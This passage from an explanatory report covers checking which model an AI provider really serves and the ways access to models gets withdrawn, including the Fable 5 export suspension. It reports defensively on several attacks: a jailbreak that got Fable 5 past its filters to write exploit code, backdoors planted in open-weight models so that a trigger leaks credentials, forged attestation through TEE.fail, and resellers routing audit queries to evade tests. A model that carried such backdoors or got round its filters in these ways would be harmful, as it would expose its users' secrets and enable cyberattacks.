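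An honest provider can fail a check that compares its answer to a prompt with the answer from a trusted copy of the model, even when random sampling is switched off for both. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt through the same model and engine 1,000 times without random sampling and got 80 different answers.

The cause is the rounding described earlier, which makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A model does billions of such additions per token, so their order can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks.

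In a September 2025 passage quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines Lab argued that the same prompt can get different answers mainly because the load on the server varies. The load determines the batch size, which changes how the engine divides up its sums. The shop's answer about a parcel can therefore change because more people are using the same replica. Engineers had often blamed such changes on chips that finish parallel steps in an unpredictable order.

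Engineers can write routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *LLM-42* (2026), vLLM and SGLang have adopted this approach. *EigenAI* (2026) reports identical results on two separate machines with H100 chips, even when the batch size varied by 20 per cent, but no matches between an H100 and an older A100. Customers can therefore make an exact comparison only if they know the provider's chips and software and can use the same ones, which is rarely the case. Cai and colleagues compared the outputs of several services on 100 prompts with those of their own copies of two small models, and found no exact matches. A practical check has to allow for small differences and still detect a substituted model.

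### Comparing many answers with a trusted copy

One solution is to compare the overall pattern of many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text:

1. The customer chooses some prompts, such as 25 unfinished Wikipedia paragraphs, and collects about ten continuations of each from the provider and ten from a trusted copy, using the same settings.
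2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token.
3. The program averages these counts within each source and between the two sources, and combines them:

distance = agreement within the trusted copy + agreement within the provider − 2 × agreement between them

4. The program shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time, to see how large it gets by chance.

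Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the provider also agree at 12, and an answer from the trusted copy agrees with one from the provider at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If only eight of 1,000 random shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

In simulations, the test detected compressed and watermarked models a median of 77.4 per cent of the time across the cases. The team then applied it to 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints differed from the published weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, while all those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. These results are for services as they were two years ago, but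 they showed that a customer could run such an audit for less than a dollar.

A failed test doesn't identify the cause. Perplexity's answers varied less than the trusted copy's, which could be because Perplexity ran a different model or used a lower temperature than the team requested.

Cai and colleagues then tried to defeat such tests by mixing answers from a compressed, 8-bit version of a model with answers from the original. When the compressed version supplied 20 per cent of the answers, Gao's test raised an alarm about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider. For smaller models, it detected fewer than 20 per cent of the substitutions even when the compressed version supplied every answer, well below what Gao and colleagues had found for similar changes. Text classifiers they trained to tell compressed models from originals did no better than guessing.

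Standard benchmarks were also little help in detecting a substituted model. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a common knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8. The small gap suggests that customers given the 8-bit version lose little on such questions, though they may lose more on other tasks and are still not getting what they paid for. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the right model.

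### Finding a substitute in a tenth of the traffic

A provider that replaces only some answers saves less money but is harder to catch. If it sends 10 per cent of requests to a substitute at random, the chance that 30 requests include at least one substituted answer is

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96 per cent

This is only the chance of receiving a substituted answer. Recognising one is much harder. Suppose a check flags 30 per cent of substituted answers and 1 per cent of genuine ones. With 30 requests, an honest provider has a 26 per cent chance of at least one flag, so one flag is weak evidence of substitution. With 200 requests, an honest provider would average two flags and the dishonest one about eight. Raising an alarm at six or more flags would catch the dishonest provider about 80 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse the honest one about 2 per cent of the time.

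*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test of this kind for open-weight models. The test uses a trusted copy of the model to score how surprising each answer is. It then adjusts the assumed temperature so that the whole batch's scores centre on zero, which cancels most of the effect of the provider's settings. Then it counts the answers that still score as very surprising. The alarm threshold comes from trial runs of the genuine model under 16 to 19 settings that an honest provider might use.

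The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent on 26 endpoints that the company classed as honest. The table gives the detection rates for endpoints that were advertised as serving Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested at their default settings.

| Substitute that answered 10 per cent of requests | Detected with 200 requests | Detected with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
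| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from another developer | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 69 per cent | 93 per cent |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |

The last two rows show the same substitute model run by two hosts, so a host's settings alone can decide whether the test works. The test accepts 8-bit weights as genuine, so it isn't meant to catch that form of compression. The company found that its own adaptation of Gao's older test detected none of the 10 per cent substitutions under the same conditions, with answers of at most 30 tokens.

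Customers can't run a closed model such as Claude themselves because they don't have its weights, but they can use the developer's own API as the trusted copy. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When a user asks for a random number or colour, each model gives certain answers more often than others. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service.

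Suppose the official model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers and the reseller's model picks it in 20 of 50. A chi-squared test puts the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at 0.5 per cent. The team combines the five results with a formula that lets one revealing question outweigh several uninformative ones. Even if the other four questions each give 50 per cent, the combined figure is 2.5 per cent, below the usual 5 per cent threshold.

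When the substitute model supplied every answer, the test usually distinguished between 16 current models, including those from the same family. An audit of 250 requests cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents for the four models the team priced.

But the test can also reject an honest reseller. When the team kept the right model and only added an instruction to answer directly, in lower case or in a fixed format, DeepSeek's model failed at least 99 per cent of the time. A failed test therefore shows only that something differs from the official service, which may be the weights or a hidden prompt. A dishonest reseller can also pass the test if it notices one account asking for a random colour 50 times and sends those requests to the real model. The shop would do better to mix such questions into its normal traffic over several days.

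A customer without a trusted reference can compare an endpoint's current answers with its past ones. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for rented models, points out that this reveals only a change over time. It can't show that the endpoint served the right model to begin with, and no comparison of answers can verify the charge for hidden reasoning tokens.

### What unofficial resellers supplied

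The best evidence that substitution happens comes from unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers don't. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three services, using a program that matches answers to the most similar model in a database. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. At two of the services, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

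The program wrongly failed 3 per cent of endpoints that the team knew were running the advertised model. At that rate, about one of 24 such endpoints would fail by mistake, so error alone is unlikely to explain eleven failures. Some of the matches are still doubtful. Two endpoints sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini matched the larger GPT-4o and GPT-5, and a seller trying to save money would be unlikely to make that swap.

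Passing the fingerprint test did not guarantee quality either. All three services passed it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet answered only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent for Google's own service. A hidden limit on reasoning could cause this, but the team couldn't establish the cause. The figures cover three services chosen for their popularity, and are weak evidence about large cloud providers or routers that disclose which hosts they use.

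### Recomputing an answer

A verifier with a copy of the weights can check a single answer much more closely. Many engines pick each token by adding a random number to every candidate token's score and taking the highest total. A verifier that knows the seed can reproduce these random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues run the prompt and the finished answer through the verifier's trusted copy in one pass, as in prefill, and compare each token with the one the copy would have picked.

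In the parcel example, scores of 2.00 for "tomorrow" and 0.61 for "Friday" correspond to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the seed adds 0.30 and 1.70, the totals are 2.30 and 2.31, and the verifier picks "Friday". If the provider answered "tomorrow", its token's total is only 0.01 lower, which rounding can explain. A gap of 4 would be much harder to explain that way. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with gaps from trusted machines, which may include several types of chip.

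In the team's tests, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to separate a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly. Bad answers from a substitute that differs this much are fairly easy to recognise, so a check of 30 random answers comes close to the 96 per cent calculated above. Smaller changes are harder to detect. With one model, the team accepted output from both A100 and H200 chips as legitimate, and the normal variation between the chips partly hid a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

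Rechecking also takes fairly little computing time, because prefill processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode. Repeating every answer would add about 20 to 33 per cent to the time spent generating them, and checking a random sample would add far less. At temperature zero the engine uses no random numbers, so a customer can already check an open-weight model without the provider's help. At other temperatures the provider has to share or accept a seed. Only the developer or somebody it trusts can check a closed model. A developer could also use the method to find accidental faults on its own servers.

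Providers can help by sending a compact record of the model's intermediate results with each answer. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes such a record, over 1,000 times smaller than the full results, which a third party can recompute on a different type of chip. Karvonen and colleagues object that TOPLOC's threshold misses small changes such as compression. They also point out that a provider could write any text, run the right model over it afterwards and send a valid record, because the record shows only that the model processed the text.

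Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to rerun the model, but they remain far too slow for a chat service. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model, plus 23 days of preparation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the computation. In its largest reported breakdown, one inference still took 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent on a whole-number version of the calculation. Checking the proof took 46 seconds. The system proved five of 163 chunks of the computation. A wrong model would alter most chunks, but if a cheat altered only one, a random sample of five would include it about 3 per cent of the time.

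*IMMACULATE* (2026) applies the same idea to whole requests. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests and only afterwards demands proof for some of them, so the provider can't single those out for better treatment. The provider must agree to be audited, and a small shop can't insist on it.

### Attestation

Attestation checks the machine instead of its answers. The process has four steps:

1. As the machine starts, its security hardware computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. Engineers call the result a measurement. One of the measured programs contains the hash of the correct weights file and refuses to load any other.
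2. The customer's software sends a random number. The hardware signs a report that contains this number, the measurement and a public encryption key. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.
3. The customer's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with a published value.
4. If both are correct, the customer encrypts its prompt with the key in the report. A developer that wants to protect its model can release the key to the weights in the same way.

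The last step links the report to the request. Without it, a provider could present a report from a machine running the expected software and send the prompts to another machine. The published value is only useful if outsiders know which software it identifies, so the operator has to publish the software or let auditors build it and confirm that the hash matches.

The protection adds modest overhead. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced throughput by 3 per cent and increased the wait for the first token by 16 per cent. With a single request, it reduced throughput by 15 per cent. The results could differ for a model spread over many chips, because the protection also has to cover the links between them.

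Apple has used attestation on a large scale since October 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service. It lists the measurement of every release in a public log, from which it can't delete entries without being noticed, and lets researchers inspect the software. The user's device sends a request only to machines whose measurements are in the log.

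CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, announced its Zero Trust AI Framework in October 2026 for businesses that run their own models on rented machines. The company says some parts are available and others are still to come.

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | CoreWeave's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the machine | The user's device, automatically | The customer's key manager or other software |
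| What the measurement has to match | An entry in Apple's public log | Whatever the customer requires |
| Access by the operator's staff | No remote login to running machines | Only when the customer authorises it; described as available |
| Keys for stored data | Apple's system manages them | The customer keeps them; described as available |
| Protection of data during computation | In service, built into Apple's own machines | Planned, first on selected machines; Nvidia's Rubin systems arrive in late 2026 |

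The last row matters most for a customer that doesn't want to trust the operator. A customer that holds its own keys can stop CoreWeave from reading stored files, but once a machine has received the key, the weights and prompts are readable in its memory. CoreWeave says only that it "intends" to extend Nvidia's protection to that stage. Until it does, a customer can check which software started on the machine but has less protection against anyone who later gains control of it.

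Apple's customers get the check without any effort, but they have to trust one company for the chips, the software and the service. CoreWeave's customers have to decide which measurements to accept, though they can rely on a separate chip maker. People who use an application built by one of these customers still have to trust that business's decisions, unless it passes the attestation on to them.

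### What a valid report leaves open

A measurement identifies software but does not show that it is safe. A report is still valid if the software has an undiscovered flaw, like the one in SGLang that an attacker exploited at NEAR AI. A report also covers only the machine that issued it. If the shop's request first passes through a router that can read it, the router could change the prompt before the attested machine receives it.

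Attackers can also defeat the hardware protection behind attestation. In October 2025 the TEE.fail attack used a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. On Intel machines it extracted the secret keys that sign attestation reports, which made it possible to forge reports for machines without the protection. On AMD machines it extracted keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's reports. The attack requires physical access to the server. The provider or its data centre has that access, and the provider is the party that a suspicious customer wants to check. Attestation therefore protects better against a remote hacker or a dishonest administrator than against a provider willing to tamper with its own machines.

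Even a perfect report doesn't show how the model will behave. The hash of the weights confirms that the machine loaded a particular file, but it can't show whether the model in that file has a hidden loyalty.

### Signed weights

Attestation also assumes that somebody has published the right hash for the weights. A developer can publish a hash signed with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that a downloaded copy is the one the developer released. This matters most for open-weight models, which many people copy, alter and upload again under similar names.

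Microsoft and Nvidia recommend such signatures in joint guidance from October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They advise companies to confirm where a model came from before they test how it behaves, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is". If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

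Two experiments support this order. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to plant a hidden behaviour in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the altered model ran inside a coding tool and the trigger appeared, it leaked the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's weights. A few hundred ordinary test questions would probably not reveal either change, but a signature check would detect any change made after the developer signed the file.

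A signature can't reveal a fault that was in the file before it was signed, and it offers no protection if a thief has the developer's signing key. It also stops matching when a host compresses the weights, because an 8-bit version is a different file with a different hash. The developer can sign its own 8-bit version. If the host signs one, the customer knows who made the file but has to either trust the host's account of how it was made or rerun the conversion and compare the results.

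## Restricting or withdrawing access

Customers can lose access to a model within hours. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its newest model, Claude Fable 5, for all customers worldwide because the US government had barred foreigners from using it. Other cut-offs have come from commercial disputes and objections to what a customer was doing. Cut-offs differ in how much access they remove and how much warning customers get.

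### From one key to a whole model

An operator can revoke an API key, ban a customer, disable a capability, block a country or withdraw a whole model. Narrow restrictions require good evidence about who is misusing the service, while broader ones require less but cut off more people who did nothing wrong.

| What the operator cuts off | How | Usual speed | Who suffers from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
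| A key | The gateway rejects it | Seconds or minutes | One application, until its owner installs a new key |
| A customer | The gateway rejects all the account's keys | Minutes | The customer's business and everyone it serves |
| A capability | A filter blocks certain requests, or the operator removes a tool | Minutes with an existing filter, weeks with a new one | Everyone with a legitimate use for it |
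| A country | The gateway checks internet addresses, payment details or identity papers | Hours for internet addresses, much longer for papers | Ordinary residents, while determined users disguise their location |
| A model | The gateway stops accepting the model's name | Minutes or hours | Every user of that model |

The speeds are rough estimates, and they leave out the time it takes to decide.

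If someone steals the API key a parcel shop uses for its customer assistant, cancelling that key is enough to shut out the thief, and the assistant works again once the shop installs a new one. Suspending the shop's whole account because one visitor misused the assistant leaves everyone waiting for a parcel without it until someone at the provider reads the shop's appeal.

A developer that runs its own service can make all five cuts. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon controls the gateway and holds the copy of the model, so Anthropic has to ask Amazon to withdraw a model there. In Microsoft Foundry, either company can technically cut off a Claude customer, because Microsoft controls the account and Anthropic runs the model. An inference provider can make all five cuts on its own service, but its customers can usually find another host for the same open weights. When someone runs open weights on rented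 chips, the owner of the chips can end the rental but can't easily remove one capability or one model from the machine.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong filters against cyberattacks and other misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

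The US Commerce Department's order arrived on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company switched off both models for everyone the same day. Its other models stayed available.

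Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a person is, and a payment card shows where the bank is, but neither distinguishes a Canadian visiting Seattle from an American who lives there. When a business uses one key for all its staff and customers, Anthropic can't tell the individuals apart. It would have needed identity papers from each person. Checking 100 million people with 99.9 per cent accuracy would still have meant getting 100,000 wrong.

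Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving American businesses that vouched for their staff, but it would have borne the risk that some of those assurances were false. It had good reason to cut off too many people rather than too few, because it faced these penalties and had no grace period in which to build a narrower block.

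### What triggered the order

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through Bedrock. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its filters. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's statement of 12 June had mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities and no exploit code, so the later account is the better source on what Amazon found.

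Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and much older. If Anthropic ran these tests fairly, foreign attackers could already get the same help from other models, so removing Fable 5 withheld very little from them.

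But the comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A method that gets past the filters on an easy task might, with some work, get past them on a hard one. Anthropic replies that it deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin, and that Amazon's method got only requests within that margin past the filters. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. An outsider would need Amazon's report and the test results to judge how close the method came.

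The government gave a broader reason. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Jeffrey Kessler defended the decision before a House committee in July. He heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member asked him about a Wall Street Journal story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and followed from the government's own evaluation of the risks.

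When the committee pressed Kessler on who had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency shutdown over the old safeguards, but it is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, not a statement from CAISI. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release.

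### The dispute over basis and proportion

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a clear statutory process based on technical facts. It objected that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that the same standard would prevent any developer from releasing a new model, since every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter.

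Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lutnick cited two legal grounds, the department's authority to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and its controls on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds some factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported hacking abilities. It finds no precedent for using that worry to demand a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

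Lawyers also doubt that a foreigner who gets an answer from a model has received an export. The user never gets the weights or source code, and BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes a possible government reply, that distillation makes access a little like handing over the technology. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on a very large number of another model's answers and so copies some of its abilities. The essay points out that the rules don't treat sharing a compiled program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from the program to its source code.

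On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued over the order. Kessler told the committee that no other department had reviewed the letter beforehand and that the rules for such letters did not require a review.

Even if the government was right about the risk, the order was poorly suited to it. It barred a hospital in Toronto but would have let an American criminal keep using the model if Anthropic had been able to keep it running for Americans. A short deadline for blocking the technique in Amazon's report would have dealt with the bypass that prompted the order without interrupting everyone else's service.

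### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for "certain trusted partners", including foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of partners at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 came back before the version with more filters. That makes sense if the government's main difficulty was not knowing who the users were, because it could check a list of organisations but not the general public.

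Fable 5 could not return until Anthropic had trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer required a licence (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services on 1 July, after 19 days, and to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds soon afterwards.

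A block rate of 99 per cent still leaves room for persistence. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. Monitoring whole accounts could also catch someone who keeps trying.

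The new filter also blocks ordinary users' harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article that discloses a link to Amazon's board, describes complaints within days about blocked coding tasks and basic biology questions, and reports that Anthropic promised to reduce these false alarms. The company had in effect replaced the withdrawal of a whole model with a tighter limit on one capability.

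Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score them on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they take to use and how easily others could find them. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third because it consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The scale will therefore help in the next dispute only if companies and governments agree on how to weigh the four scores and what total justifies a shutdown.

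### Limiting a capability to vetted users

An operator can keep a dangerous capability available to some people by checking who they are. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, but the public gets strict filters and selected defenders get looser ones.

OpenAI has adopted a similar division for GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of selected testers can use the full functions. OpenAI has said it plans to widen this access over time.

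Vetting makes monitoring much more practical. Suppose 100 organisations each have 50 users, each of whom has 20 conversations a day. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of these 100,000 conversations produces 100 false alarms, which one reviewer can read in a working day. The reviewer also knows each user's employer and job, and can ring the organisation to ask about anything odd. However, thieves will try to steal these accounts, because each one gives access to abilities that an ordinary subscription doesn't.

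Choosing which users get access causes less visible harm than wrongly suspending an account, because a suspended customer will complain, while an organisation that never got onto the list may not know what it is missing. A volunteer who maintains widely used software, or a hospital with two IT staff, may need the tool as much as a large bank does but have no contact at the developer. Foreign defenders are at a particular disadvantage when a government helps to choose. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the sudden loss of the two models weakened allies' cyber capabilities, and the first list of approved users consisted of US organisations.

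The government is increasingly involved in these lists. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give it access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with it to choose early users. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models this way, starting with a small group whose names it had shared with officials. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow this route, which makes the arrangement less voluntary.

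### OpenAI and Cursor

In August 2026 OpenAI decided to stop supplying the coding tool Cursor because it distrusted Cursor's new owner, SpaceX. SpaceX, which already owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would end the contract on 12 November.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains why the company decided to end Cursor's access to its models. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It did not accuse Cursor of anything. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and it gave the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days. During that period, Cursor would keep its existing OpenAI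 models but get no new ones.

OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex, and competes with SpaceX's Grok models, so it may have had a commercial motive as well as the stated one. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5 per cent, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. The loss would have been small for Cursor, but not for the developers who had built their work around those models.

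These developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering their own OpenAI keys and paying OpenAI directly. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, points out that they would still have lost some features, because some of Cursor's functions work only with models that Cursor supplies. This option also limits how much the cut-off could have protected OpenAI, since its models' answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX owns.

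OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that it extended access on 12 November without setting a new date. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the deal adds protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company has explained these protections or published the price.

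OpenAI may have found a technical way to enforce its terms, as it suggests, or the notice may have served mainly as pressure in a negotiation. Either way, the developers had three months to decide whether to rebuild their tools, and those who rebuilt them at once did so for a cut-off that didn't come.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In 2025 Microsoft restricted a customer's access because of what the customer was doing with its services. On 6 August the Guardian, working with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military intelligence unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft commissioned an outside review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

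Smith said the reviewers had not looked at the customer's stored data, because Microsoft's privacy commitments forbade it. They had relied on Microsoft's business records, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. A cloud provider can learn from such records how much storage a customer buys, where that storage is located and which AI services the customer pays for. The records are much weaker evidence of what the stored files contain, and in this case the first clear warning came from journalists.

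Microsoft ended only particular subscriptions and kept its other contracts with the ministry, including those for cybersecurity. It did not act until 50 days after the article. By then, the Guardian reported, the unit seemed to have moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands. The decision denied the unit Microsoft's services from then on but had little effect on data it had already moved.

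A faster suspension might have stopped the transfer. It would also have meant acting against a government based on a newspaper report, and a provider that did this regularly would sometimes cut off hospitals or power companies over false stories. One compromise is to freeze the disputed service during the review and leave the rest of the account active.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

All these cut-offs work because the customer has to send each request to somebody else's machine, but a person who has downloaded the weights doesn't have to. The 140 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 70B take about 19 minutes to download over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, and the model then runs without contacting Meta. The developer can delete the file from its website, end the licence and ask hosting companies to stop serving the model, but it can't reach the copies on other people's disks. It also can't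 add a filter to those copies if somebody finds a dangerous ability after publication.

Other companies also build new models from published ones. *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, a UA.News summary of a CNBC report, reports that Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Composer 2 would keep working even if Moonshot withdrew K2.5.

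Governments can still restrict who uses such a model. Two US House committees have proposed banning Chinese models from federal computer systems and federal contract work, and Cursor told them it would look into phasing out Chinese open-weight models. A ban works on companies that want to stay within the law, but it does little to stop a criminal who has a copy of the model and rents a machine to run it. The remaining control is therefore over the chips, and BIS has announced a rule meant to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to them.

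A developer that wants to be able to withdraw its model after letting others run it has to arrange this before sending out the first copy. It can distribute encrypted weights and release the key only to machines that pass an attestation check. If the developer later refuses a machine the key, that machine can't load the model again after a restart. The method fails permanently if anyone extracts a decrypted copy.

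### Preparing to lose a model

A customer needs to know where it uses a model before replacing it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), June advice from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests searching for both direct and indirect uses. A sales tool may call the model through another supplier, or a forgotten alias or fallback rule may point to it. Software that automatically adopts the newest model was especially at risk in June because it could have switched to Fable 5 on a Tuesday and stopped working that Friday.

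The customer also has to test the substitute while the original is still available. The parcel shop has 200 conversations a day, so it could have collected only about 600 with Fable 5 before the suspension. It needs 2,900 to detect a drop from 80 to 77 per cent. A shop that began testing on 13 June would have had nothing to compare the substitute with. Keeping a fixed set of test questions and saving each model's answers helps, as does staying on the older model until the new one has been available for some weeks.

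Which substitute works depends on the kind of cut-off:

| Substitute | If the developer suspends the account | If the developer withdraws one model | If a government bars foreigners from one developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model on the same account | Fails | Works | Works if the order covers only newer models |
| Same model through a cloud provider | May work | Fails if the withdrawal covers the clouds | Fails |
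| Another developer's model | Works | Works | Works unless a similar order covers it |
| Open weights on the customer's own machine | Works | Works | Works |

In June an older Claude model was enough, and many customers could have switched by changing one line of their software. Moving to another developer takes longer, since prompts and tools written for one model often need rewriting for another. Running an open-weight model on the customer's own machine is the safest protection against a cut-off, but the customer has to buy and run the machine, and the answers may be worse.

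An unused account with a second provider is a poor backup because its rate limits are usually low, and after a large withdrawal thousands of other customers will be switching at the same time. A customer can raise those limits and find problems early by sending 5 per cent of its ordinary traffic to the second provider all year. It should also check that its own data rules allow the switch, because the second provider may store prompts that the first one deleted.

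A customer can ask for a contract that guarantees a minimum notice period, a written reason, a named person who hears appeals, and a review before one user's misuse leads to the suspension of the whole account. It should also look for change-of-ownership clauses like the one in Cursor's contract, particularly if it expects to be sold. A large customer can negotiate these terms, but the parcel shop will probably have to accept the standard ones. None of these protections would have helped on 12 June, because a provider can't promise to ignore an order backed by criminal penalties.

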